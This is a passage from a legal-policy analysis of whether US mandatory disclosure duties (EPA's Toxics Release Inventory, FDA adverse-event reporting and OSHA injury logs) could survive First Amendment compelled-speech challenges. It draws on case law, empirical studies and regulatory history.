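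A challenger could still object to the form's name, since a company has to file a "toxic chemical release form" even if it denies that the chemical is toxic. This objection resembles the one to "conflict free" in the conflict-minerals case, but it is weaker because section 313 only requires a company to report numbers on a government form, and EPA publishes them.

Leaving out risk makes the form easier to defend in court but less useful to people who live near a plant. They want to know whether the air is dangerous, and they cannot learn that from pounds of toluene. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that EPA dropped such risk estimates from a separate dataset. EPA had published estimates of cancer risk from air pollution there for more than two decades, but its latest update included only the raw pollution figures. A researcher at the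 Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had used EPA's risk findings to identify 23 sterilization plants whose ethylene oxide emissions raised the risk of cancer.

### The national figures

EPA's latest full analysis appears to be the one for 2023, published in August 2025. That year, 21,669 facilities reported handling 34.6 billion pounds of listed chemicals as waste. According to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*, they recycled, treated, or burned for energy 90 percent of this waste and released the other 10 percent. About two-thirds of the releases went to land, largely at metal mines, which have to move large amounts of rock.

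Reported releases fell by 54 percent between 1998 and 2023, while the economy grew by about three-quarters. But releases rose toward the end of that period, from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.28 billion in 2022 and 3.35 billion in 2023 (Borst, 2025, *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*). The 2021 figure may have been unusually low because of the pandemic.

Publicity does not explain all of the long-term fall in releases. Air releases dropped by 245 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, and EPA attributes 138 million pounds of that to electric utilities, a sector with only 388 reporting facilities. Many utilities closed coal-fired plants in those years because gas was cheaper, and others installed equipment to comply with emission limits. Those changes account for much of the drop and would probably have happened without the inventory.

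The list of chemicals is still growing, mostly because of PFAS. A 2019 law adds them automatically when EPA takes certain regulatory steps. EPA (2026) added another, PFHxS-Na, on 23 February 2026, the day before it proposed to cut back the risk management rules. That brought the number of listed PFAS to 206. The first reports on PFHxS-Na are due 1 July 2027, according to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026). Facilities have filed few PFAS reports so far. For 2023, 61 facilities reported on 46 of the 189 PFAS then listed, according to EPA. In October 2023 the agency ended an exemption that had let facilities ignore PFAS in low concentrations, so later years may show more reports.

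### Whether publicity reduces pollution

Section 313 does not require anyone to reduce toxic releases. Its supporters have long argued that publishing the data achieves some of what regulation would, and President Clinton wrote in a 1995 memorandum that the right to know gives businesses a "strong incentive" to prevent pollution. The classic evidence comes from two studies of the data's first publication, in June 1989.

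*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) compared each listed company's stock return on the day the inventory was published with the return predicted from its usual relationship to the market. The companies lost a statistically significant average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures. Investors had evidently learned something new, although they may have been more worried about future clean-up costs and lawsuits than about public disapproval.

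Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, then followed the companies whose share prices had fallen most. These companies later cut their reported emissions by more than others in the same industries, which fits the theory that investor pressure made them act. The cuts could also be partly a statistical effect, because a company whose first figures shocked investors may have had an unusually bad year or overestimated its emissions out of caution, and its later figures would then have fallen anyway.

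No study can compare emissions before and after the reporting duty began, because there was no comparable national record before 1987. There is also no natural comparison group, because the duty began everywhere at once, as it did for risk management plans.

Research on house prices partly avoids this problem. Mastromonaco (2015), in *Do Environmental Right-to-Know Laws Affect Markets?*, used a change in the reporting rules that added existing California plants to the inventory. Because the plants were already there, any effect should come from the information. Homes within about a mile lost up to 11 percent of their value. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, found no significant effect of reported releases on house prices in Massachusetts. Buyers may respond to learning that a plant is listed but pay little attention to how many pounds it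 reports.

Plants that report to the inventory seem to affect their neighbours' health. Currie, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values*, studied 1,600 openings and closings of these plants. They found raised levels of toxic air pollution only within a mile of a plant. Within that mile, an operating plant increased the probability of low birthweight by about 3 percent. The study did not measure the benefit of publishing emissions data, but it shows that the government has a substantial interest in the subject.

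The evidence for the Toxics Release Inventory is better than what the government has for risk management plans or had for the conflict-minerals rule. Markets responded to the data, and some companies then reported lower emissions, but a court applying intermediate scrutiny would still want to know whether the air got cleaner.

### Real reductions and paper reductions

The factory in the example could report a large improvement next year without changing its operations. If its manager had first assumed that the hoods caught 15,000 pounds and then adopted the figure of 20,000, reported releases would fall by 30 percent even though the same amount of toluene escaped. The incentive that makes publicity effective also gives companies a reason to look for such revisions.

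*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the emissions companies reported with readings from EPA's air monitors. Large reported drops did not always coincide with similar drops in the measured concentrations. That alone does not prove that companies reported falsely, because the monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report.

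Their second test used Benford's law to check for signs of invented or careless numbers. The law describes a pattern found in many kinds of data, in which more figures begin with 1 than with 2, more with 2 than with 3, and so on. The monitor readings followed this pattern, so accurate reports should have too. The reports for two of the 12 chemicals in the study, lead and nitric acid, did not. This casts doubt on those two sets of figures, but the other ten look plausible.

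Reclassifying waste can have the same effect as a new estimate. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, found that some of the largest reported falls in waste came from plants that had redefined their on-site recycling so that it no longer counted. The totals have also changed because EPA has added industries and chemicals and altered reporting thresholds over the years. A facility that drops just below a threshold disappears from the data even if it still pollutes. EPA tells readers to compare only years with consistent reporting requirements, and its trend charts leave out gas processing plants for that reason.

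Some of the decline is certainly real. Closing a coal-fired power station, for example, ends its emissions, whatever the estimation method. But the inventory is better for identifying large polluters than for measuring how much any one facility has improved.

### The lawsuits

Companies have sued over the inventory many times, usually to keep a chemical or an activity out of it. In *Troy Corp. v. Browner* (1997), manufacturers challenged a 1994 rule that added 286 chemicals, nearly doubling the list. They argued that EPA had to consider whether people were likely to be exposed to a chemical before listing it for long-term health effects. The D.C. Circuit rejected that reading of the statute and upheld nearly all the listings.

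Industry won in *American Chemistry Council v. Johnson* (2005). EPA had refused to remove methyl ethyl ketone, a common solvent, from the list because its vapour helps to form smog. The same court ruled that a chemical must do harm through its own toxicity to be listed, and that contributing to smog was not enough. The ruling ended the reporting requirement for the solvent nationwide.

Thresholds and exemptions have led to similar lawsuits. Metal companies challenged EPA's 2001 decision to lower the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds, arguing that the agency had used scientific criteria unsuited to metals, and a district court ruled against them. In 2003 Barrick Goldstrike, a gold-mining company, persuaded a district court that EPA had wrongly denied it an exemption for traces of chemicals in waste rock. Mines then reported smaller releases, partly because they no longer had to count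 that rock.

Environmental groups have sued too. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a group sued a Chicago manufacturer that had not filed its forms for years. The company filed them after receiving notice of the suit, and the Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing because nothing it asked for would remedy the past delay.

A more recent dispute concerned section 304 of the same act, which requires immediate notice of dangerous releases. Environmental groups objected when EPA exempted fumes from animal waste on farms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the exemption in *Rural Empowerment Association for Community Help v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). It agreed that the groups had standing because they had lost access to information, but found that EPA had read the statute correctly and adequately explained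 its decision. Farming associations joined the case to defend the exemption, also relying on the wording of the statute.

The courts decided all of these cases on statutory interpretation, scientific evidence, administrative procedure or standing. None of the rulings was based on the First Amendment. This is a selection of prominent cases, so a company may have raised a compelled-speech claim in a lesser-known one.

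One appeals court has mentioned section 313 in a First Amendment ruling. *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001) concerned a Vermont law that required labels on lamps containing mercury. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the requirement under Zauderer. It listed section 313 among the many established disclosure laws that a stricter test would expose to searching review, a result it called "neither wise nor constitutionally required". Nobody had challenged section 313 in the case, so the remark is not a holding, and it came 17 years before *NIFLA*. But it shows that at least one court considered the inventory so plainly lawful that a legal test threatening it was probably wrong.

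## Adverse-event reports for drugs

Much of what a drug company reports about harm comes from doctors, nurses and patients, whereas a factory works out its own figures for the Toxics Release Inventory. The company passes on what they tell it even if it thinks the illness was unrelated to its drug.

### From thalidomide to the current rule

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. FDA had not approved it, but the scandal led Congress to pass the Drug Amendments of 1962, best known for requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The amendments also made companies keep records of how patients fared on approved drugs and send FDA the reports it required, so that the agency could decide whether to withdraw an approval. That provision is now section 505(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

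Trials before approval are too small to find every danger. If a drug harms one patient in 20,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 14 percent chance of including even one such patient.

The current regulation, 21 CFR 314.80, dates from February 1985, and FDA has amended it twelve times. FDA's *Postmarketing Safety Reports for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2014) made electronic filing compulsory.

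### What a company must report, and when

The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* defines an adverse drug experience as any adverse event associated with a drug's use in people, "whether or not considered drug related". This includes overdoses, withdrawal symptoms and a drug's failure to work. The company must review information from any source, including medical journals and other countries.

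An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a new or longer hospital stay, significant or lasting disability, or a birth defect. Other events may count as serious if, based on "appropriate medical judgment", they endanger the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes.

An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. Only the label counts, so an event can be unexpected even if pharmacologists had predicted it from the way the drug works.

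If an event is serious and unexpected, the company must send FDA a "15-day alert report" within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must then investigate and send anything new it learns within another 15 days. Other events go into periodic reports, due every quarter for three years after approval and once a year after that. FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company doesn't keep the required records or file the reports.

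A valid report needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and a suspected reaction. Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, listed these four criteria in a procedure that FDA reviewed in a warning letter, *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026). A patient can be identifiable without being named, and the company gives each patient a code instead.

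### One patient's liver injury

Veozah (fezolinetant) treats menopausal hot flushes. FDA approved it in May 2023, with a label that already warned of raised liver blood test results. FDA (2024) later described a patient whose tests had been normal before treatment. Within 40 days of starting Veozah, the patient had nausea, itching, dark urine and yellow skin. One liver enzyme was at more than ten times its normal level, and bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, at more than three times. The prescriber found no other cause using an ultrasound scan and tests for viral hepatitis. The patient recovered gradually after stopping the drug.

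FDA does not say who sent it the report. Suppose that the prescriber phoned the manufacturer, Astellas, on 1 March. The company's safety unit would first confirm that it had the four elements of a valid report, then decide whether the injury was serious. FDA mentions no hospital stay, so that decision might depend on a medical judgement that a jaundiced patient with these results was at risk of something worse.

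Next, the unit would compare the injury with the label. In the regulation's own example, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, because necrosis is more severe. By the same reasoning, an injury with jaundice was unexpected for Veozah. The alert report would be due by 16 March.

The report would contain the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose and dates of treatment, test results, any other medicines and a short medical narrative. It would also record whether the problem eased when the patient stopped the drug and whether it came back if the patient started again. Doctors use those two facts to judge whether a drug caused an injury, but the regulation does not list the company's own opinion about the cause among the report's contents.

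FDA's reviewers concluded that Veozah had injured this patient, and on 12 September 2024 the agency announced a new warning about liver injury and recommended more frequent blood tests. The announcement cited only one case, though American retail pharmacies had dispensed Veozah to an estimated 28,700 patients in May 2024. In December the agency added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

### Reporting without admitting

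The last paragraph of the regulation states that a report, or FDA's release of it, does not necessarily reflect a conclusion by the company or FDA that the drug caused the harm. A company "need not admit, and may deny" that its report is such an admission. This removes one reason not to report, since a company might otherwise fear that an injured patient's lawyer would use the report as an admission that the drug caused the injury.

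The rule also weakens a compelled-speech claim, because a drug company doesn't have to imply any guilt when it files an adverse-event report, unlike the companies in the conflict-minerals case. For example, it might report that a doctor described jaundice in someone who took its drug, which is true even if gallstones caused the jaundice. The Supreme Court also observed in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a securities case about a cold remedy, that the mere existence of adverse-event reports does not show that a drug caused the events.

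The nearest precedent may be *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a tax case described in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The Eighth Circuit rejected a compelled-speech challenge to a federal form that required details of the people behind large cash payments. It reasoned that the plaintiff only had to give the government information that clients had volunteered to him, and did not have to spread a message he disagreed with. A drug company that passes on what a doctor reported by telephone is in much the same position.

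A drug company's right to deny causation would not be enough on its own to make the reporting mandate constitutional. In 2014, at an earlier stage of the conflict-minerals litigation, the D.C. Circuit held that letting a company explain a compelled statement does not cure a First Amendment violation, because speakers can almost always add an explanation. The government has a stronger argument against drug companies than it had against the conflict-minerals companies, because an adverse-event report by definition makes no claim about causation, and the disclaimer confirms this.

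Vanda Pharmaceuticals sells the sleep drug Hetlioz and would like to promote it for jet lag, a use FDA has not approved. Under 2025 guidance, it would have to add that the drug's safety and effectiveness for jet lag have not been established. According to Steptoe's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA*, the company believes they have been, and argues that FDA is forcing it to express an opinion it does not hold on a matter of good-faith debate. Vanda could not make that argument about an adverse-event report, which would state that a patient on Hetlioz had fallen ill.

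### Where judgement enters

A company still has to use judgement before it files. Two doctors could disagree about whether a fainting episode endangered a patient, or whether "cerebral vascular accident" on a label is specific enough to cover a particular kind of stroke. Under the regulation, it does not cover a stroke caused by a travelling clot. These decisions mostly affect how quickly FDA learns of an event. If the company decides that a spontaneous report from an American patient is not serious, it still includes the event in its next periodic report.

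Causation matters more for events in studies carried out after approval. The company must send an alert report about such an event only if it concludes that there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. Filing therefore implies that the company thinks the drug may have caused the event, which makes the no-admission rule more useful here than for a doctor's telephone call. But a reasonable possibility is a low standard, and the company itself decides whether the event meets it.

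Periodic reports call for more opinion. Each must include "a narrative summary and analysis" of the period's information, an analysis of the alert reports, and a history of actions such as label changes. A First Amendment objection to the regulation would probably start with the word "analysis". FDA could not fully answer it by pointing out that the company writes to an agency, since the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the child-safety reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* even though California argued that they were confidential. The subject matter would help FDA more, because the company analyses reactions to its own product, a scientific task, and the regulation does not prescribe its conclusions.

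FDA has resisted attempts to make the reporting of ordinary cases depend on causation. Novo Nordisk's written procedure let staff reject a case if the person reporting it thought the drug was not to blame. The company dropped the case of a consumer who had a disabling stroke while taking liraglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, and who said the two were unrelated. The company found in its own review that such exclusions complied with foreign regulators' rules but not with American ones, and FDA cited the procedure as a violation. Novo Nordisk said it had since submitted the missing alert reports and was changing its procedures, but FDA wanted more detail.

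The American approach collects more irrelevant cases than one that filters for causation. It is also easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge, because the company has less to decide.

Nobody can usually tell from one stroke in an older patient whether a drug caused it, so analysts also look for patterns across many reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

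Here a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the reaction, and b is the number of its other reports. c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose 50 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention liver injury, compared with 1 percent of reports about other drugs. The ratio is 5 percent divided by 1 percent, or 5. That is a signal worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the drug harms the liver. Doctors may have reported more liver injuries because they heard a rumour about the drug, or its users may already have had liver disease. FDA publishes its own list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, so the public statement that a drug may be dangerous comes from the agency.

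### Missing, duplicate and incomplete reports

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had entered the official reporting system. The median share of reactions missing from the system was 94 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. For serious reactions, the median was 80 percent in general practice and 95 percent in hospitals.

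*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (Alatawi and Hansen, 2017) compared the number of reports in FDA's database with an expected number based on drug labels, published research and estimates of how many people used each drug. For statins, which lower cholesterol, between 0.01 and 44 percent of events appeared in the database, depending on the drug and the reaction. For biological drugs and drugs whose effective dose is close to a toxic one, FDA had received reports of roughly 20 to 33 percent of the minimum expected number of serious events. Some combinations of drug and reaction exceeded 100 percent, which suggests the method is rough.

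Much of this gap lies outside the companies' duty, because federal law generally does not require doctors or patients to report drug reactions, and a company cannot report a case it never hears about. Reporting rates seem to depend heavily on local habits. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction were reported to the national programme, and an Australian study in which doctors at a single centre had reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions.

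Companies also mishandle some cases. In December 2024 a consumer told Novo Nordisk about suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide. The case stayed in "medical review" until FDA inspectors noticed it, and the company submitted it after 58 days instead of the required 15. The company had also discarded a report of a man's death for lack of a patient identifier, but the inspectors found the identifier in the company's files.

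Other cases are reported more than once. FDA staff examined 2,297 reports from 12 of the agency's safety reviews and classed 901 of them, or 39 percent, as duplicates (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025, *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*). The proportion ranged from none in one review to 94 percent in another, and the reports were a convenience sample, so the figure for the whole database could be quite different. Only 16 percent of the sets of duplicates matched on all seven details the researchers compared, which makes duplicates hard to find by computer.

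The reporting duty probably creates some of this duplication. If several companies sell the same generic drug and a journal describes one patient's reaction to it, each company may send FDA a 15-day alert report. In the study, 92 percent of the duplicates were 15-day reports, compared with 72 percent of the other reports. Duplicates can also create false signals. If 30 of the 50 liver reports in the earlier example were copies, removing them would lower the ratio from 5 to about 2.1.

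Many reports lack basic facts. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, looked at almost 270,000 reports to the FDA about diabetes drugs. Half had no event date, almost half had no patient age, and only 30 percent had all seven items they checked. Serious reports were more complete, but 32 percent of those still had no patient age.

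These failings would ruin a database meant to measure how common a reaction is, and FDA said it could not determine how likely liver injury was in people taking Veozah. They do less damage to a system that looks for unknown dangers, because one thorough report can be enough to reveal one. According to FDA's *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting*, reports about individual patients are the most common source companies use to update safety information on labels. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny and asked whether the reporting duty directly advances public health, the government could show it these label changes, but it has no comparable record for risk management plans.

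### Daily publication and a new database

For years FDA published the reports quarterly through the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In August 2025 it switched to daily updates (HealthDay, *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events*, 2025). On 11 March 2026 it launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to combine seven databases covering drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food, tobacco and other products. According to FDA, the old databases together received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run.

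FDA planned to include all the products it regulates by the end of May, but in July it was still implementing the system, according to its website. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the change affects how FDA publishes reports but not companies' duty to submit them.

On launch day the new system held 32.8 million reports about drugs and biological products, including 2.9 million in which the patient died, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026). Anyone can now search them without specialist software, but Lakhan warns that the counts do not measure risk, because the database does not show how many people took each drug. Zantac, a heartburn drug, has more than 356,000 reports. FDA had it taken off the market in 2020 over a contaminant, and thousands of users sued, which probably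 encouraged people to report. The arthritis drug Humira has even more reports, partly because so many patients have taken it for so long.

Faster publication gives drug companies more reason to complain, since a reported death can appear next to a product's name before anyone has investigated it. But the FDA publishes the reports, so a company would be objecting mainly to the government's speech. Companies are also free to dispute the reports in public.

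### Marketing cases and safety reports

Drug companies have experience litigating First Amendment cases. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), they and several data firms challenged a Vermont law on records of which doctors prescribe which drugs. Sales representatives use these records to tailor their pitches. Unless the doctor consented, the law barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing and drug makers from using them in marketing. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 because it singled out marketing, and drug marketers in particular, for restriction.

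The next year, in *United States v. Caronia*, the Second Circuit threw out the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a narcolepsy drug, Xyrem, for uses FDA had not approved. Doctors may lawfully prescribe drugs for such uses, and the court held that the government could not prosecute a company or its staff simply for promoting them. In 2015 a district judge in New York relied on that ruling to protect truthful statements by the drug company Amarin about a heart drug. By then the industry was also discussing compelled speech, but mainly in connection with labels. In *FDLI Symposium*, Tushnet (2015) recorded a conference on constitutional challenges to FDA, where the session on compelled speech opened with a talk on compulsory labelling.

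No court appears to have struck down, or even seriously questioned, the adverse-event rule on First Amendment grounds. The known disputes are about compliance. In 1985, for example, Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to report deaths and illnesses linked to its arthritis drug Oraflex. Novo Nordisk wrote to FDA eight times about the findings of its 2025 inspection. FDA's summary of those letters describes new procedures, training and staff, and mentions no constitutional objection. A company would be unlikely to raise one in a reply to inspectors, but Novo Nordisk had the resources to sue.

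The commercial stakes help explain the difference. Winning *Caronia* gave companies more freedom to sell their drugs. Overturning adverse-event reporting rules would save them some paperwork, but FDA would be less able to monitor drugs whose approval it can withdraw, and doctors might trust those drugs less. The legal arguments also differ, because Vermont and the prosecutors in *Caronia* were trying to stop companies from persuading doctors, while the reporting rules require a company to inform a regulator and leave it free to say what it likes to everyone else.

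The First Amendment still applies to these reports despite that difference. In *Stolfi*, which upheld Oregon's drug-price reporting requirement, the Ninth Circuit listed device makers' adverse-event reports among the many ordinary duties to inform an agency, and said such duties are subject to First Amendment scrutiny. It left open how strict that scrutiny should be for a particular report.

Drug companies' allies are preparing to resist new disclosure requirements in advertising. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, argued in December 2025 that courts should not defer to the government if it responds to unpopular drug advertisements by compelling more speech. *High-profile court decisions may undercut FDA's ability to keep drugmakers truthful* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that Jerry Avorn, a Harvard professor of medicine, warned that companies could use recent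 free-speech rulings to avoid publicising their drugs' risks. His concern was with labels and promotion rather than adverse-event reports. A company that won the right to omit a liver warning from its advertisements would still have to report new cases of jaundice to FDA.

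## Workplace injury logs

For 45 years, employers' injury logs mostly stayed in the workplace. In 2016 OSHA decided to collect them electronically and publish the data online. Seven business groups sued, arguing among other things that OSHA was compelling speech. They later withdrew that claim, so no court ruled on it. None of the other three older duties appears to have drawn a compelled-speech claim.

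### What an employer must record

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 directs the Secretary of Labor to make employers keep accurate records of work-related deaths, injuries and illnesses, except minor injuries that need only first aid. OSHA issued its first recordkeeping rule in 1971 and rewrote it in 2001. The current rule is eCFR's *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (29 CFR part 1904). Employers that had ten or fewer employees throughout the previous year don't have to keep a log, and neither do most workplaces in low-hazard industries, such as law firms and clothing shops.

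According to OSHA, other employers must record a new work-related case if the worker dies, passes out, misses work, has to switch to lighter duties or a different job, or needs more than first aid. They must also record any significant injury or illness diagnosed by a doctor or another licensed health professional.

Suppose a warehouse worker cuts a hand while opening a box. If a nurse closes the cut with adhesive strips, that counts as first aid, and the employer does not have to record it. If a doctor stitches it, the employer must enter it in the log within seven days.

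Deciding whether work caused an injury can take more judgement. A worker with a bad back may have hurt it lifting boxes at work or digging the garden at home. Under part 1904, a case is work-related if something in the work environment caused it, contributed to it or significantly aggravated an existing condition. OSHA presumes that injuries and illnesses arising at work are work-related, apart from listed exceptions such as the common cold. The employer may still get this wrong, but is judging something that has already happened, unlike a company writing the alternative scenario in a risk management plan.

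A note to the rule's first section, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 29. Labor § 29.1904.0 Purpose*, says that recording a case does not mean that the employer or employee was at fault, that anyone broke an OSHA rule, or that the worker qualifies for compensation. This resembles the no-admission rule for drug reports but covers less, because an employer that logs a back injury still accepts that work at least contributed to it.

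### Forms, posting and urgent reports

Employers use three forms. Form 300 is the log, with a line for each case listing the worker's name and job, the date, the injury and what caused it. Form 301 is a fuller report on each case, including how the injury happened and who treated it. Form 300A is a one-page annual summary with totals but no names, plus the average number of employees and the hours they worked. A company executive must certify the summary.

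The employer must then display Form 300A at the workplace from 1 February to 30 April. In one respect this is closer to ordinary compelled speech than filing a report with an agency is, because the employer delivers the message to its workers. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit relied partly on compelled-speech cases when it struck down a federal labour board's rule requiring employers to display a poster about the right to join a union. But the government wrote that poster, whereas Form 300A contains the employer's own figures.

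Employers must report the most serious cases to OSHA without waiting for the annual summary. They have eight hours after learning of a work-related death, and 24 hours after learning of an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. This applies even to employers too small to have to keep a log. A death must be reported only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident, and a hospital stay only if it begins within 24 hours of the accident and involves treatment rather than just observation or tests.

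### The incidence rate

A large factory will usually have more injuries than a small one, so safety officials compare rates:

Rate = N × 200,000 / H

N is the number of recorded cases in a year and H is the total hours everyone worked. The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people would work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.

A factory that recorded 7 cases in 400,000 hours, roughly the work of 200 full-time employees, would have a rate of 7 × 200,000 / 400,000, or 3.5 cases per 100 full-time workers. In 2021 the national rate was 2.7 and the rate for warehouses was 5.5, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), an audit of how OSHA dealt with warehouse injuries.

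OSHA also calculates a rate that counts only cases in which someone missed work, changed jobs or had restricted duties. If 4 of the factory's 7 cases were of this kind, the rate would be 2.0. OSHA has used this rate to choose workplaces for inspection.

Injury rates can mislead when a workplace is small. In a workshop with 20 full-time employees, who together work about 40,000 hours a year, one broken wrist produces a rate of 5.0, almost twice the national figure for 2021. A year without injuries produces a rate of zero. Neither rate is much evidence of how safe the workshop is. When OSHA proposed to publish the data, poultry and turkey producers told the agency that injury rates often don't reflect the quality of a safety programme, and that inviting the public to judge employers by raw figures contradicted a "no-fault" recordkeeping system.

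### How the log became public

OSHA itself once opposed publishing injury data. When The New York Times sued the Labor Department for the data, the department argued that releasing information from Form 300A could cause "substantial competitive injury" to employers. The newspaper won the case in 2004.

In November 2013 OSHA proposed that large employers send it all three forms every quarter. It planned to put the data online, expecting employers to improve safety to protect their reputations. It received nearly 2,000 comments. Some commenters warned that employers would instead protect their reputations by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. The final rule, issued in May 2016, therefore also required "reasonable" procedures for reporting injuries and banned retaliation against workers who used them. OSHA suggested that some bonus schemes might break this rule, such as those paying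 employees up to $1,500 if nobody reported a recordable injury.

The rule required annual rather than quarterly filing, and OSHA has since changed twice who must file the detailed forms:

| Rule | Who files Form 300A | Who files data from Forms 300 and 301 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Workplaces with 250 or more employees, and those with 20 to 249 in designated industries | Workplaces with 250 or more employees |
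| 2019 | The same | Nobody |
| 2023 | The same | Workplaces with 100 or more employees in designated high-hazard industries |

In 2019 OSHA explained its retreat by citing workers' privacy and the risk that publicity would make records less accurate. It was also resisting requests for the Form 300A summaries, and in 2020 federal courts in California and Washington ruled against it under the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government records. Workers could already read Form 300A on the wall and share its contents with anyone, so it was hard to call the form confidential.

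The 2023 rule took effect on 1 January 2024 and brought back the detailed forms, without workers' names. That April, OSHA published some of the new data and withheld the rest while it checked for details that might identify people.

The 2023 requirements still apply in December 2026. Employers must file their 2026 data by 2 March 2027, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online* (2026). The ruling came from Michigan, which runs its own safety agency. In May 2025, a judge there upheld a $600 penalty against a construction company that had kept a paper copy of its 2021 summary but had not filed it online.

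The second Trump administration has not yet tried to repeal the electronic filing rule. In July 2025 OSHA did drop an old proposal to add a column to the log for musculoskeletal disorders, such as back strain. The law firm Orr & Reno lists 30 proposals on OSHA's July 2026 agenda. Most are deregulatory, but none concerns electronic injury reports.

### The Oklahoma suit

The National Association of Home Builders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and five other business groups, three of them from the poultry industry, sued in federal court in Oklahoma on 4 January 2017. Their *Complaint* included a First Amendment claim, the sixth of seven. The groups quoted a 1986 Supreme Court opinion that a company's freedom to speak includes "the choice of what not to say". They argued that the rule made employers reveal confidential business details and would fail any First Amendment test the court applied.

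In this narrow claim, the groups objected to publication, not to keeping a log or showing it to an inspector. The only confidential details they named in it were the number of employees and the hours worked, both from Form 300A. Employers already had to display those figures to their workers for three months a year. The groups also cited OSHA's old argument about competitive injury without mentioning that the department had lost that case.

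Those figures are also about as factual as a disclosure can be, since stating a headcount doesn't commit a company to an opinion. A company may have good commercial reasons to hide how many hours its employees work, but the law usually protects such secrets through exemptions from disclosure. OSHA would also have published the data itself, as EPA does with the Toxics Release Inventory.

The groups also argued in their complaint, more promisingly, that OSHA had no evidence that publishing injury data would make anyone safer. A similar lack of proof had counted against the SEC in the conflict-minerals case. But their main argument was that Congress had let the federal mine safety agency publish such records and had never expressly given OSHA the same power.

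The court never ruled on the speech claim. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the new administration asked the court in July 2017 to pause the case while OSHA reconsidered the rule, and the judge agreed. After OSHA withdrew the requirement to file Forms 300 and 301, the groups dropped every claim about electronic filing in the National Association of Home Builders' *First Amended Complaint* (2019). Their remaining constitutional argument, based only on the Fifth Amendment, was that the word "reasonable" was too vague.

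The groups dropped their speech claim even though the filing requirement it concerned was still in place. Employers still had to send OSHA their headcounts and hours on Form 300A, and the 2019 rule had added their tax identification numbers. The most likely explanation is that OSHA by then opposed publishing the figures, which suggests that the groups cared much more about who would see them than about having to report them.

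The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma's *Order* (2024) dismissed what remained of the case on procedural grounds because the groups had not identified any member whom the rule had harmed. They had written only that "many" or "numerous" members were affected. The judge gave them 45 days to fix this and entered judgment for the government on 29 May 2024, according to Law360's court docket page, *National Turkey Federation*. The 2023 rule had restored detailed filing by then, but the groups do not appear to have revived their speech claim.

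### Inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

Employers had more success with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Part 1904 once required them to show their logs to any OSHA inspector who asked. In *Brock v. Emerson Electric* (1987) and *McLaughlin v. A.B. Chance* (1988), companies refused to do so without a warrant. The Eleventh Circuit (Alabama, Florida and Georgia) ruled for Emerson, and the Fourth Circuit (Maryland, the Carolinas and the Virginias) ruled for A.B. Chance. Both courts held that OSHA needed a warrant or an administrative subpoena, an order for documents that the agency can issue itself.

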